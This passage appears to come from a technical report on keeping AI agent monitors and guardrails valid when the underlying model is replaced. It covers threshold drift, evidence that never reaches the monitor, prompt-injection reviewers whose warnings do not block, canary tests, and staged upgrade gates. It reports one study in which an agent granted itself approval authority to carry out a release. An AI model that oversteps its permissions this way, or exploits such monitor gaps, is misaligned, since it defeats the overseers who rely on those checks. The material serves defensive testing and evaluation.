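The same failure can occur when someone updates the detector itself. According to a third-party copy of OpenAI's moderation guide, the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on its scores may need recalibration. Berlin, of Cisco, proposes a fix for security detectors, which companies retrain often. Each release comes with a table that converts its raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 always means 0.1%, so customers can keep their thresholds.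 In a test on credit-card fraud, the actual false-positive rates were within 2.3% of their targets, for targets as low as 0.1%. The test used only one detector, so it doesn't show whether the conversion stays accurate from one release to the next.

Resetting the threshold works less well for a detector with few distinct scores. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's record of actions and assigns it to one of a small number of risk levels. With the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor raised no alerts in 25 of 48 test runs. Successful agents had reached the highest risk level so often that alerting even at that level alone would have exceeded the limit. A guard model that rates text from 1 to 5 could have the same problem after an update, with one threshold flagging too much and the next flagging nothing.

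A guard model that reads only customers' messages gives each message the same score whichever model answers it, so its threshold still holds until the customers or the guard change. A guard that reads the agent's replies is affected by a swap, because the new model writes different replies. Resetting its threshold is also harder than for a probe on prompts, because a stored prompt known to be benign is still benign after the swap, but the new model's reply to it may not be. Someone has to read the new replies and confirm that they are harmless before the shop can use them to set a threshold.

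## Whether the evidence still reaches the monitor

A monitor with a correct threshold still fails if it never receives the evidence it should judge. Monitors read a software representation of what an agent does, such as a list of messages, a record of a tool call or a stream of text fragments. Other software builds that representation from the model's output and carries the monitor's verdict to the code that blocks the action. These steps form the evidence path. Replacing the model can break this path, because new models often come with new formats.

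### New formats for calls, reasoning and verdicts

GPT-5 introduced one such format. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, the model can send a tool raw text, such as a Python script or a database query, without wrapping it in JSON, the structured format of ordinary function calls. The new calls also have their own item type. A comparison of package versions on Socket shows a client library adding `custom_tool_call`, which holds its content in a field called `input`, and a separate event for streaming that content. Microsoft's *List conversation items* includes more than a dozen kinds of call, among them `function_call`, `shell_call` and `mcp_call`. A monitor that reads only `function_call` items will miss the others.

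A new model doesn't by itself change a tool's format. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that developers choose whether to declare a function tool or a custom tool. But switching models is a natural time to adopt the new model's features, and the developer who adopts them may not be the one who maintains the monitor.

A software update can also move a model's reasoning out of the text that a monitor checks. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for putting checks around a language model. Until version 0.18.0, released in November 2025, it put the model's reasoning at the start of the reply. That version moved the reasoning to a separate field, which GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), a copy of the project's changelog, lists as a breaking change. After the update, a custom monitor that searched the reply for reasoning would have found only the answer.

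The toolkit must also be able to read the monitor's own output. Version 0.24.1 of the toolkit added support in its content-safety rails for parsing responses from Nemotron 3.5, a newer model. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 began to report errors in parsing such responses, which the toolkit had previously treated as successful checks. Before version 0.24.0, a team that installed a better guard model with an unfamiliar answer format could have ended up with a guard that approved everything.

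### A match that never became a block

In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) reproduced a fault in which NeMo Guardrails let a reply through despite a positive result from its detector. The detector searches replies for forbidden text patterns and had found the one in the test reply, so the fault was unrelated to the detector's quality.

NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions* and NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* document the parts involved. The detector returns a small record in which `is_match` is true if it found a pattern. The toolkit then has to turn this record into a decision, using a mapping attached to the detector. If a detector has no mapping, a fallback applies:

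| What the detector returns | Fallback decision |
|---|---|
| True or false | Allow if true, block if false |
| A number | Block if below 0.5 |
| Anything else | Allow |

The faulty version had no mapping for this detector. The detector returns a record rather than a true-or-false value or a number, so the fallback allowed the reply whatever the record contained. The repair added a mapping that blocks on a match, which then stopped the same test reply. A better pattern would not have helped, because the detector was already right.

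NVIDIA has since removed the fallback. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* requires the built-in rails to return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text. Code that still supplies an old mapping raises an error, which is an improvement because a developer will notice it. According to the documentation, however, the toolkit doesn't apply transformations to streamed output. If the shop turns on streaming along with its new model, a rail that deletes other customers' addresses from replies will no longer remove them.

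*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports a broader version of the same fault. It tested five agent frameworks in which one component reviews the agent's input for hidden instructions. By default, all five logged the reviewer's warning and carried on. The chance of stopping an attack is the chance of detecting it multiplied by the chance that a detection leads to a block. The second chance was close to zero, so better detection would hardly have helped. Making the frameworks abort on a warning cut the pooled success rate of attacks from 48.3% to 10.8%.

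Attack success fell nearly to zero for models whose warnings the software could parse, but with Grok-4 it was still 47.3% on AgentDojo. The paper attributes the remaining successful attacks to the quality of the reviewer and to verdicts that the software couldn't read. A team that tested this safeguard with one model would therefore have to test it again with the next, even if the code that aborts on a warning stayed the same.

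### Four ways to lose the evidence

The NeMo fault is one of 18 that Liao confirmed, in 11 groups of framework projects and four programming ecosystems. For each, Liao took a public repair and ran the same test input through the version before it and the repaired version. In the earlier version the software kept running, but the evidence or the verdict went missing. Liao sorts the cases by the first assumption that broke:

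| Family | Assumption that broke | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is attached to the object that the monitor reads | In Invariant, a policy analyser, a forbidden call sat inside another message, but only the outer message carried the label "pending". The analyser matched the call and then discarded it as not pending. | 5 |
| Adapter | A positive result leads to an action | The NeMo detector found a match, but nothing mapped it to a block. | 5 |
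| Authority | The monitor uses the right source when two disagree | A structured field holds a tool call while the accompanying text looks harmless, and the monitor goes by the text. | 4 |
| Surface | All relevant content exists in a monitored place when the check runs | A monitor inspects text messages, while an image or a live stream reaches the model or the user by another route. | 4 |

Fourteen of the 18 failures occurred at points of enforcement. In five of these, the software failed to block, filter or rewrite content. In three, it failed to interrupt the agent or pass a decision to a person, and in six it failed to run or update a configured safeguard, such as a limit on automatic tool calls. Of the other four failures, three removed evidence from a verifier or a safety prompt, and one hid it from a monitoring log. The 14 enforcement failures aren't equally direct evidence of harm.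 Liao observed the framework's own action in seven, tested a configured safeguard in six, and supplied an artificial recipient for the evidence in one.

Nine cases concern a safeguard that should already have covered the affected path. Eight concern a new kind of input or output that an existing policy should have covered but didn't. Liao classifies the remaining case separately.

### A canary for the refund agent

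Liao's test, called a canary contract, follows a harmless marker (the canary) from the changed part of the software to the monitor's decision. The marker can be simple, but it has to be in the right place. If the tester puts the same marker in every field, the monitor may find it in an old field, and the test will pass even though the new field is unmonitored.

Suppose the shop's new model calls `initiate_refund` through a `custom_tool_call` item. The program that pays refunds has learned the new format, but the approval rule still reads `function_call` items. The shop could write this contract:

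| Part | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Version pair | The current wrapper, and the wrapper with a repaired parser |
| Boundary | The existing rule that every refund needs a staff approval |
| Canary | A `custom_tool_call` for a $38 refund on test order 7001, which has no approval, with no refund request in any other field |
| Visibility check | The monitor's record shows a refund request for order 7001 |
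| Decision check | The wrapper refuses the call, and the test payment system receives no request |

The shop writes the canary by hand and feeds it to the wrapper, so the result doesn't depend on whether the new model attempts an unapproved refund. Order 7001 should be an otherwise valid order in a test system. If the order didn't exist, the payment program might reject the refund for that reason, and the decision check would pass even if the monitor had done nothing.

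An ordinary functional test checks that a customer with an approved $38 refund gets the money. The table compares this with the two canary checks on three versions of the wrapper:

| Wrapper | Approved refund arrives | Monitor records the canary | Wrapper refuses the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor can't read the new field | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Monitor reads it, but its verdict has no effect | Pass | Pass | Fail |
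| Fully repaired | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The functional test passes every time because an approved refund should go through with or without a monitor. The visibility check finds the first fault but misses the second, which is the same fault as NeMo's in a different setting. Liao compared full and partial checks on five of the confirmed cases. Functional checks passed in all five, and checking visibility alone was not enough in two, NeMo and the agent framework Haystack.

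The decision check alone would catch both faults, but it wouldn't show where the path broke. The shop should also send an approved refund through the new field and confirm that it succeeds, since a wrapper that refuses everything would pass both canary checks.

The first fault would be easier to notice if the wrapper refused by default any call its monitor can't parse. A new format would then stop all refunds, and customers would complain within hours. If the wrapper forwards those calls instead, the fault may go unnoticed until an audit.

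### From framework repairs to model swaps

Liao's cases are repairs to frameworks, not observed model swaps, and the tests use fixed inputs, with no model generating text. They show that a change of format can disconnect a monitor while the application keeps working, but not how often replacing a model has this effect.

The 18 cases also can't be used to estimate how common the fault is. Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce and gave the same result every time, and the set excludes faults that nobody has repaired. A random batch of 55 merged code changes contained no confirmed case. In a later search, with the rule fixed in advance, Liao took 300 recently closed change requests. Of the 27 that matched the search terms, one was a confirmed case and three were still under investigation. But most code changes have nothing to do with monitors, so these counts are of little use for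 estimating the risk of a particular upgrade.

The cases also don't include a full sequence in which a monitor works, fails and is then repaired. Liao demonstrates the failing and repaired versions, but not an earlier version that worked. This matters less for the refund agent, because its monitor never worked on `custom_tool_call` items, which the shop didn't use. The old path can remain intact and pass all its tests while the new model's calls take a path that no one has ever monitored. For that reason, the eight cases with new kinds of input or output are probably the closest match to a swap.

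### Intercepting tool calls across frameworks

Instead of adapting a monitor to each framework, a team can intercept tool calls just before they run. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a layer that does this for 14 agent frameworks by patching the client libraries through which programs reach a model. When a response contains a tool call, the patch suspends the agent and sends the call to a gateway, which works in three stages:

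1. It extracts every piece of text from the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If it has to stop early, it marks the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for dangers such as database attacks and leaks of personal data.
3. It applies the deployer's policies and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

Extracting all the text is a sensible defence against carrier failures, since the scan no longer depends on knowing which argument holds the dangerous part. In tests, the gateway found attacks 9 and 20 levels deep and flagged one at level 50 because it couldn't read that far. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues compiled from known techniques, but this is only weak evidence about new ones. It also flagged 6 of 500 benign calls, and all six were database queries containing "OR". The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

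The layer still has to recognise a tool call, so it could miss a new kind of call item until someone updates the patch. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls made outside the patched libraries. Other products have similar gaps. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* lists what its adapters don't cover, including hosted tools, shell tools and agents used as tools. OpenAI warns that in its toolkit, tool guardrails run only on function tools that a developer has attached them to, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a new model comes with a built-in shell, a team that relied on these guardrails would need another check for it.

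The refund check is therefore most dependable in the payment service itself, where every refund has to arrive in one format, whichever kind of call the model used. Putting the check there is also the easiest way to satisfy the premise that every effect passes through the wrapper.

A monitor that intercepts actions at the right place can still fail if the agent can create the evidence it checks. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports three attempts to defeat its own enforcement mechanism, two of which exposed real defects. In one, a release required prior authority, but the agent had access to the tools for granting it. The agent granted itself authority and carried out the release, which satisfied the rule. The repaired version records who performed each step and ignores grants by the agent. The paper concludes that whether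 enforcement is complete depends on the available tools, not on the set of rules. An organization that gives its new model more tools should check whether any of them can write to the approval record.

### Changes that are safe only separately

Teams rarely replace the model without changing something else. In the same month, they may rewrite the prompt for the new model, add a tool and clear out old memories. Testing each change separately isn't enough. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this for agents that update their own harness, meaning the prompts, memory, skills and tools around the model.

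One update to the refund agent might let it remember a bank account that a customer mentioned. Another might let the refund tool accept an account number, where before it always paid the original card. The agent needs both the remembered account and a tool that accepts it to send a refund there. After both updates, it can send the money to an account that never paid for anything, and the shop may have no rule against this because it used to be impossible.

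Zhang and colleagues looked for such pairs by running each task in four configurations: the original harness, each update alone, and both together. A pair was eligible only if the first three configurations were safe and neither update alone spoiled the task. They counted a failure when a violation appeared only with both updates, and found 43 such failures in three benchmarks. They also found 18 failures that needed three updates, where every smaller combination was safe. No attacker was involved, and the model, Qwen3-32B, stayed the same throughout.

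The failure rates vary too much between benchmarks to generalise. On AgentDojo, 14% of eligible pairs failed, but all the tasks there were variants of one refund calculation, and the updates comprised one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, 1.5% failed.

Their monitor keeps a map of which components might interact dangerously. An update changes only the neighbouring part of the map, where a small language model judges which new combinations are plausible. While the agent works, the monitor checks an action only if all the components in a mapped combination are active. The table shows the time each method added per task and the residual failures, which are eligible pairs whose violation still reached execution.

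| Method | AgentDojo, of 157 | Agent-SafetyBench, of 11 | Agent Security Bench, of 1,243 | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 22 | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80.5–139.5 |
| SHE (re-tests the whole harness) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77.1–137.8 |
| HarnessLens (re-tests affected behaviour) | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17.4–33.8 |
| Interaction map | 2 | 0 | 1 | 19.8–32.5 |

The map reduced the residual rate to at most 1.27% and triggered a check on 20% to 34% of actions. Task success was about the same as with a check on every action, or slightly better. But an extra 20 to 30 seconds is a long wait for a customer in a chat window. The safety results are also better than a deployer should expect, because the checker applied each benchmark's own criterion for a violation. The experiment therefore tests mainly whether the map triggers a check at the right moment. A shop would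 need its own checker, which would make mistakes.

Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. With *n* versions of each of three kinds of component, 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations mix at least two kinds. Ten versions of each give 1,300 combinations, and one more version of any one kind adds 120. Zhang and colleagues didn't replace the model, but all of these combinations run on it, so after a team replaces it, the team's earlier test results cover only the old model.

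## When a new version may take the old one's place

A team that replaces a model has to decide how much new evidence it needs before the new version goes live. Programmers have a strict standard for replacing components, called substitutability. In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing require that any property programmers can prove about objects of the old type also hold for objects of the new type, so that code that relied on the old component keeps working without changes.

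For assume-guarantee contracts, the standard becomes a refinement rule. A new contract with assumption *A*′ and guarantee *G*′ refines an old one with *A* and *G* if

*A* implies *A*′, and, wherever *A* holds, *G*′ implies *G*.

A new component can replace the old one only if it requires nothing more from its inputs and surroundings and still keeps every guarantee the old one made. For example, if the old refund agent needs an order number in the customer's message and guarantees that a refund never exceeds the approved amount, the new agent must work with just the order number and never refund more than the approved amount.

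| New agent | Assumption | Guarantee | Can replace the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can also find the order from an email address | Weaker | Same | Yes |
| Needs the order number in a fixed format | Stronger | Same | No |
| Always refunds exactly the approved amount | Same | Stronger | Yes |
| Rounds refunds up to the next dollar | Same | Weaker | No |

A frozen monitor also has a contract, though usually an unwritten one. A probe set to flag 1% of benign prompts relies on those prompts scoring roughly as they did on the old model. A new model can meet the agent's contract in full and still break this assumption, because that contract doesn't cover the activations the probe reads.

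A team can rarely prove that one language model refines another. The proof would have to cover every text a customer might send, and nobody has a description of the model's computation that is short enough to reason about. Also, many of the guarantees are rates, which vary with the customers. The team can prove only what the wrapper enforces, such as the approval rule, and has to test everything else.

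### Equal scores and lost cases

Average scores are a poor test of whether a new agent can replace the old one. Suppose the shop runs both agents on the same 1,000 tasks, and each completes 920.

| | New agent succeeds | New agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent succeeds | 880 | 40 |
| Old agent fails | 40 | 40 |

The scores are equal, but customers with one of the 40 tasks in the top right cell have lost a service that worked. Such cases are called negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues used the term in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), which trained image classifiers to produce fewer of them.

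Bansal, Nushi and colleagues described the harm in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People who work with an AI adviser learn where they can trust it, so an update that makes the adviser more accurate on average can still make the team's decisions worse. The paper measures compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 880/920, or 96%, in the example. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues extended the work to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024) and cut negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Their method requires extra training, so a shop that rents its model can count the flips but can't use the method to reduce them. An update can also make the shop's monitors less reliable, because developers tuned the monitors to the old model's mistakes, much as people learn when to trust an adviser.

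Song constructs an example in which a higher overall score hides a flip. A team edits the prompt of an agent that approves product reviews. Needless refusals fall from 10 of 20 cases to 3, but the agent now publishes 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data, up from none in the old release. Song proposes setting a separate pass mark for each scenario and allowing no failures on safety rules. The same applies to prompt edits made to suit a new model.

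To compare two versions on the same tasks, Song recommends McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks where they disagree:

χ² = (|*n*₀₁ − *n*₁₀| − 1)² / (*n*₀₁ + *n*₁₀).

Here *n*₀₁ counts tasks that only the new version passes, and *n*₁₀ counts tasks that only the old one passes. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the shop's example the value is about 0.01, because 40 gains offset 40 losses. The test shows only whether the new version is better or worse overall, so someone still has to read the 40 losses.

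Some flips also occur without any update. If an agent had the same 0.92 probability of completing every task, running it twice on 1,000 tasks would produce about 74 negative flips. The real number would be lower, because an agent fails some tasks every time and never fails others. The shop can measure it by running the old agent twice before attributing any flips to the new one.

### How many runs a test needs

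The calculation behind Gao's minimum of 299 benign examples also applies to clean test runs. After *n* independent runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100 violations a month for a shop with 10,000 monthly requests. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs.

Release rules can be less strict than they sound. Song requires each safety case to pass every one of three to five repeated trials, but a case that fails 10% of the time would still pass all five trials 59% of the time. The rule's strictness comes more from the number of different cases than from the repeats.

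Comparing two versions takes more runs than checking one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number of runs per version is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Old violation rate | New violation rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |

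If the shop only wants to know whether the new version is worse, a one-sided test lowers the figure in the second row to about 1,800. A team that runs 100 test conversations can't tell whether violations have doubled from 1% to 2%. This is one reason to enforce a rule in the wrapper where possible, since a guarantee there doesn't depend on sample size.

### AgentAssay's verdicts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, builds these calculations into a testing tool for agents. A test can return pass, fail or inconclusive. The tool runs the agent several times, computes a 95% confidence interval for its success rate, and compares the interval with a required rate. If the whole interval is at or above the requirement, the agent passes. If it is entirely below, the agent fails. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs:

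| Runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | Pass |

When comparing two versions, the tool reports a regression only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a limit the team has chosen. It reports a pass only if the test was large enough to detect such a drop. A third verdict, "inconclusive", keeps a team with too few runs from taking "no significant difference" as approval.

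To save money, the tool can test sequentially and stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a regression. A score starts at zero, falls by 0.118 with each success and rises by 0.693 with each failure. The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and each failure cancels about six successes.

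Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models in three settings, at a total cost of $227. Sequential testing stopped after 22 trials, while a fixed-length test used 100. But the agents succeeded in every trial of that comparison, which is why the number was always 22. The saving would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

The tool can also summarise each run as a fingerprint, a list of numbers such as tools used, steps taken, reply length and errors, and test whether the average fingerprint has changed. In the headline result, this test detected 86% of behavioural changes and pass/fail tests detected none. That comparison needs the same caution, because the success rate stayed at 100% and the pass/fail tests were therefore correct to report no regression. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

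Fingerprints may be more useful for deciding when to remeasure a monitor than for deciding whether to release a model. Almost any new model will have a different fingerprint, since average output in these trials ranged from 106 tokens for one model to 561 for another. A different fingerprint shows that a monitor tuned to the old model's output is receiving different input and needs to be measured again, even if the new model is no worse.

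Testing a swap always requires new runs because, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, no records of a new version exist until someone runs it. This rules out the tool's largest saving, which comes from testing with stored records alone. The team can still reuse the old version's records and run only the new one, which roughly halves the number of runs.

### What a clean test can miss

All these figures describe only the tasks in the test. Suppose the new agent mishandles 0.5% of ordinary refunds and 5% of exchanges, and exchanges make up 2% of the test set. The test will show an error rate of about 0.6%. If exchanges rise to 30% of requests after Christmas, the rate becomes about 1.9%, though neither the agent nor the monitor has changed.

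The runs also have to be independent. Thirty messages repeated ten times provide much less evidence about other customers than 300 different messages. Bhardwaj points out that some providers store replies and return them for identical requests, so ten repeats may amount to one run. A provider may also update the model during a test. And if another model grades the runs, its mistakes affect the measured success rate.

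Testing more scenarios raises the chance of reporting a regression that isn't real. With 20 scenarios, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false regression is 64% if the tests are independent. The tool corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each scenario, which takes more runs.

### A staged gate for upgrades

Since no test before release is enough, a team can let the new version take over in stages. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, describe such a gate for robots whose skills, such as grasping an object, come as replaceable software modules. It has seven stages:

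1. **Registration.** The new version enters a registry with its origin, permissions and dependencies. It can't run live yet.
2. **Compatibility checks.** Software compares it with the old version and with the current rules.
3. **Sandbox.** It performs test tasks in isolation, with added noise, delays and missing tools.
4. **Shadow deployment.** It receives the same live input as the old version, but only the old version acts.
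5. **Gated activation.** It takes over, with limits or a person's approval where the setting is risky.
6. **Online monitoring.** The system watches for changes in success, rule violations and recovery.
7. **Rollback and audit.** If the new version deteriorates, the old one returns, and the system keeps a record of every decision.

The second stage includes four kinds of compatibility. Interface compatibility means that the rest of the system can still call the module. Policy compatibility means that the existing rules cover everything the module can now do. Behavioural compatibility concerns how the new version's success, timing, retries, violations, anomalies and recoveries compare with the old version's. Recovery compatibility means that the system can still stop the module, switch to a fallback and return to the old version.

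Qin and colleagues illustrate the last two with an upgraded grasping module that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment step. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so it passes a monitor that checks single actions. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the system can no longer return to the old version because the rollback procedure relied on the alignment step.

The gate was tested on a simulated robot arm. In each repeat, 18 of the 42 candidate modules were good and 24 had planted faults. The first compatibility screen accepted all the good modules and stopped 18 of the faulty ones. The number stopped depended heavily on the screen's thresholds. It fell to 9 when they were 10% looser and rose to 24 when they were 10% stricter.

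A second experiment ran six rounds of upgrades, with 15 repeats. These are the averages after the final round:

| Approach | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations | Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every upgrade | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Use the gate | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The gate raised the average completion rate by 1.9 percentage points over never upgrading, about a quarter of the 7.4 points gained by installing every new version. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that the gate keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. The completion results are also much less clear than the safety result, because completion rates varied a lot between repeats and the gap between the gate and installing every version was not statistically significant.

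Shadow deployment caught 40% of the regressions detected before activation. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only with live timing. After the researchers disturbed the sensors, the actuators or the objects, rollback succeeded in only 79.6% of attempts, even in a simulator that can restore an earlier state instantly.

The faults matched the categories that the checks test for, which probably makes the results look better than they should. No language model was involved. Qin and colleagues argue that the four checks apply equally to a new checkpoint of an end-to-end model, but they haven't tested this. They also estimated most of the stages' contributions from recorded data, without running the reduced versions in full. The stages are a sensible plan for a language-model agent, but the percentages don't apply to one.

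### One update of the refund agent

Suppose the shop runs an open-weight model on its own machines, so it can use every kind of monitor, and wants to install a new release. It first saves the old weights, the benign test prompts, the old model's hidden states on those prompts, and the error rates at which it approved each monitor. Then it works through the checks below. The results shown are invented for illustration.

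| Step | Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a canary through every kind of call that the new model can make | The refund rule has no record of shell commands | Repair: remove the shell tool, then repeat |
| 2 | Try an unapproved refund, one above the limit and an approved one | The wrapper refuses the first two and pays the third | Keep the rule |
| 3 | Measure the probe's AUROC on labelled prompts | 0.95 before, 0.94 after | Keep the probe |
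| 4 | Measure the probe's false-positive rate on 4,000 benign prompts | 4% instead of 1% | Repair: re-set the threshold on half the prompts; the other half gives 1.1% |
| 5 | Have people read 600 new replies that the guard model passed | None is harmful | Keep the guard |
| 6 | Recount the transitions that the sequence monitor uses | The agent returns to check an order less often | Repair: replace the old probabilities |
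| 7 | Run the whole agent on 1,000 stored tasks | 40 negative flips, of which 12 are unfinished exchanges | Repair: send exchanges to staff |
| 8 | Run the new agent in shadow for a week | The wrapper would refuse about as many calls as before | Release to 5% of customers |

The shop checks the evidence path first because a monitor with no input raises no alarms, which would look like good behaviour in every later test. It checks the action rules next because they take little work to check and limit the damage if a later check misses something. It measures AUROC before resetting the threshold because no threshold will work for a probe that no longer separates harmful prompts from benign ones. After resetting the threshold in step 4, the shop also has to confirm that the probe still catches enough of the harmful prompts. If it doesn't, the shop realigns or retrains the probe and returns to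 step 3. A shop with dozens of probes could use Duan's predictor to choose which to measure first.

Step 5 takes the most work. By the 3/*n* rule, 600 clean replies mean that at most about 0.5% of the replies the guard passes are harmful. If the shop had approved the guard at 0.1%, it would need 3,000 clean replies. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning needs the same checks and one more, in which testers give the agent tasks where it is known to misbehave and see whether its reasoning reveals the misbehavior.

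The shop tests the whole agent last because the monitors affect what it does. A tighter threshold blocks more conversations, and a blocked call may lead the agent to try something else. After any repair, the shop also has to repeat the checks that depend on what it changed. For example, rewriting the prompt to fix the exchanges may change the activations, replies and action sequences, so the shop has to repeat everything from step 3.

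Stored tasks must allow for the fact that a new model may look things up in a different order. Song recommends simulated tools that choose their answer by the arguments of the call, so that an agent that reads the refund policy before the order still receives the right record. Shadow runs are limited because the customer answers the old agent, so after the first reply the new agent is following a conversation it didn't shape. The shop also has to replace the new agent's payment tool with a dummy, or each customer might receive two refunds.

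The decision rules should exist before the results do. A reasonable set for this shop would be:

- **Release** if every action rule holds and every monitor meets the error rates at which the shop approved it.
- **Repair** if a check fails for a known reason that the shop can fix in the parser, the threshold, the probe or the agent's list of tasks.
- **Keep the old model** if a monitor still misses its approved rates after repair and no wrapper rule covers the same harm.
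- **Roll back** after release if an unapproved refund reaches the payment service, or if harmless messages trigger the probe far more often than expected.

At a rate of 1%, the shop should expect about 10 flags in its first 1,000 honest requests. Twenty or more flags would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A wave of fraud could also cause a jump in flags, so someone should read the flagged messages before deciding.

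A rollback has to restore the old model's threshold and transition probabilities along with its weights, and it may also have to restore the old prompt and tool formats. Song therefore treats the release manifest, a record of all the versions deployed together, as the unit of rollback. A rollback can't recover money that the agent has already sent, which is a good reason to start with 5% of customers.

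A shop that rents its model follows the same order without the probe, but it has a deadline. Once the vendor retires the old model, the shop can no longer roll back to it and has only its fallback form. It should start the limited release well before the shutdown date. Song treats such a forced migration as a new release with its own verification, even if the shop hasn't changed its code.

### Legal rules on changes after approval

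Regulators face a similar question when the maker of an approved product wants to update its model. Two of the best-known answers are in US medical-device law and the EU's AI Act, though neither would normally apply to an agent that pays refunds.

Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. Under the FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled device software, from December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes acceptance criteria, and the authorisation doesn't cover an update that fails them or that the plan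 doesn't describe. The modifications should be specific, and the manufacturer should be able to verify them, so a plan to install whatever model a vendor releases next would probably be too vague.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, though its high-risk requirements do not apply yet. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe a future replacement of the whole model. A deployer that makes a substantial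 modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

The main difference is who agrees to the plan. The FDA reviews it before the product is sold. Under the EU rules, many providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so outside bodies might not see the list of planned changes until an authority asks for it.

Neither regime explicitly requires a runtime monitor to be revalidated after a model update, but both can require it indirectly. If a monitor is part of an authorised medical device, the validation protocol for a new model should cover the device with its monitor, and the manufacturer can include the monitor's error rates in the acceptance criteria. In the EU, a provider may rely on a monitor to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, accuracy or human oversight. An update that makes the monitor ineffective then affects compliance, and the provider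 can't know whether this has happened without testing the monitor again.
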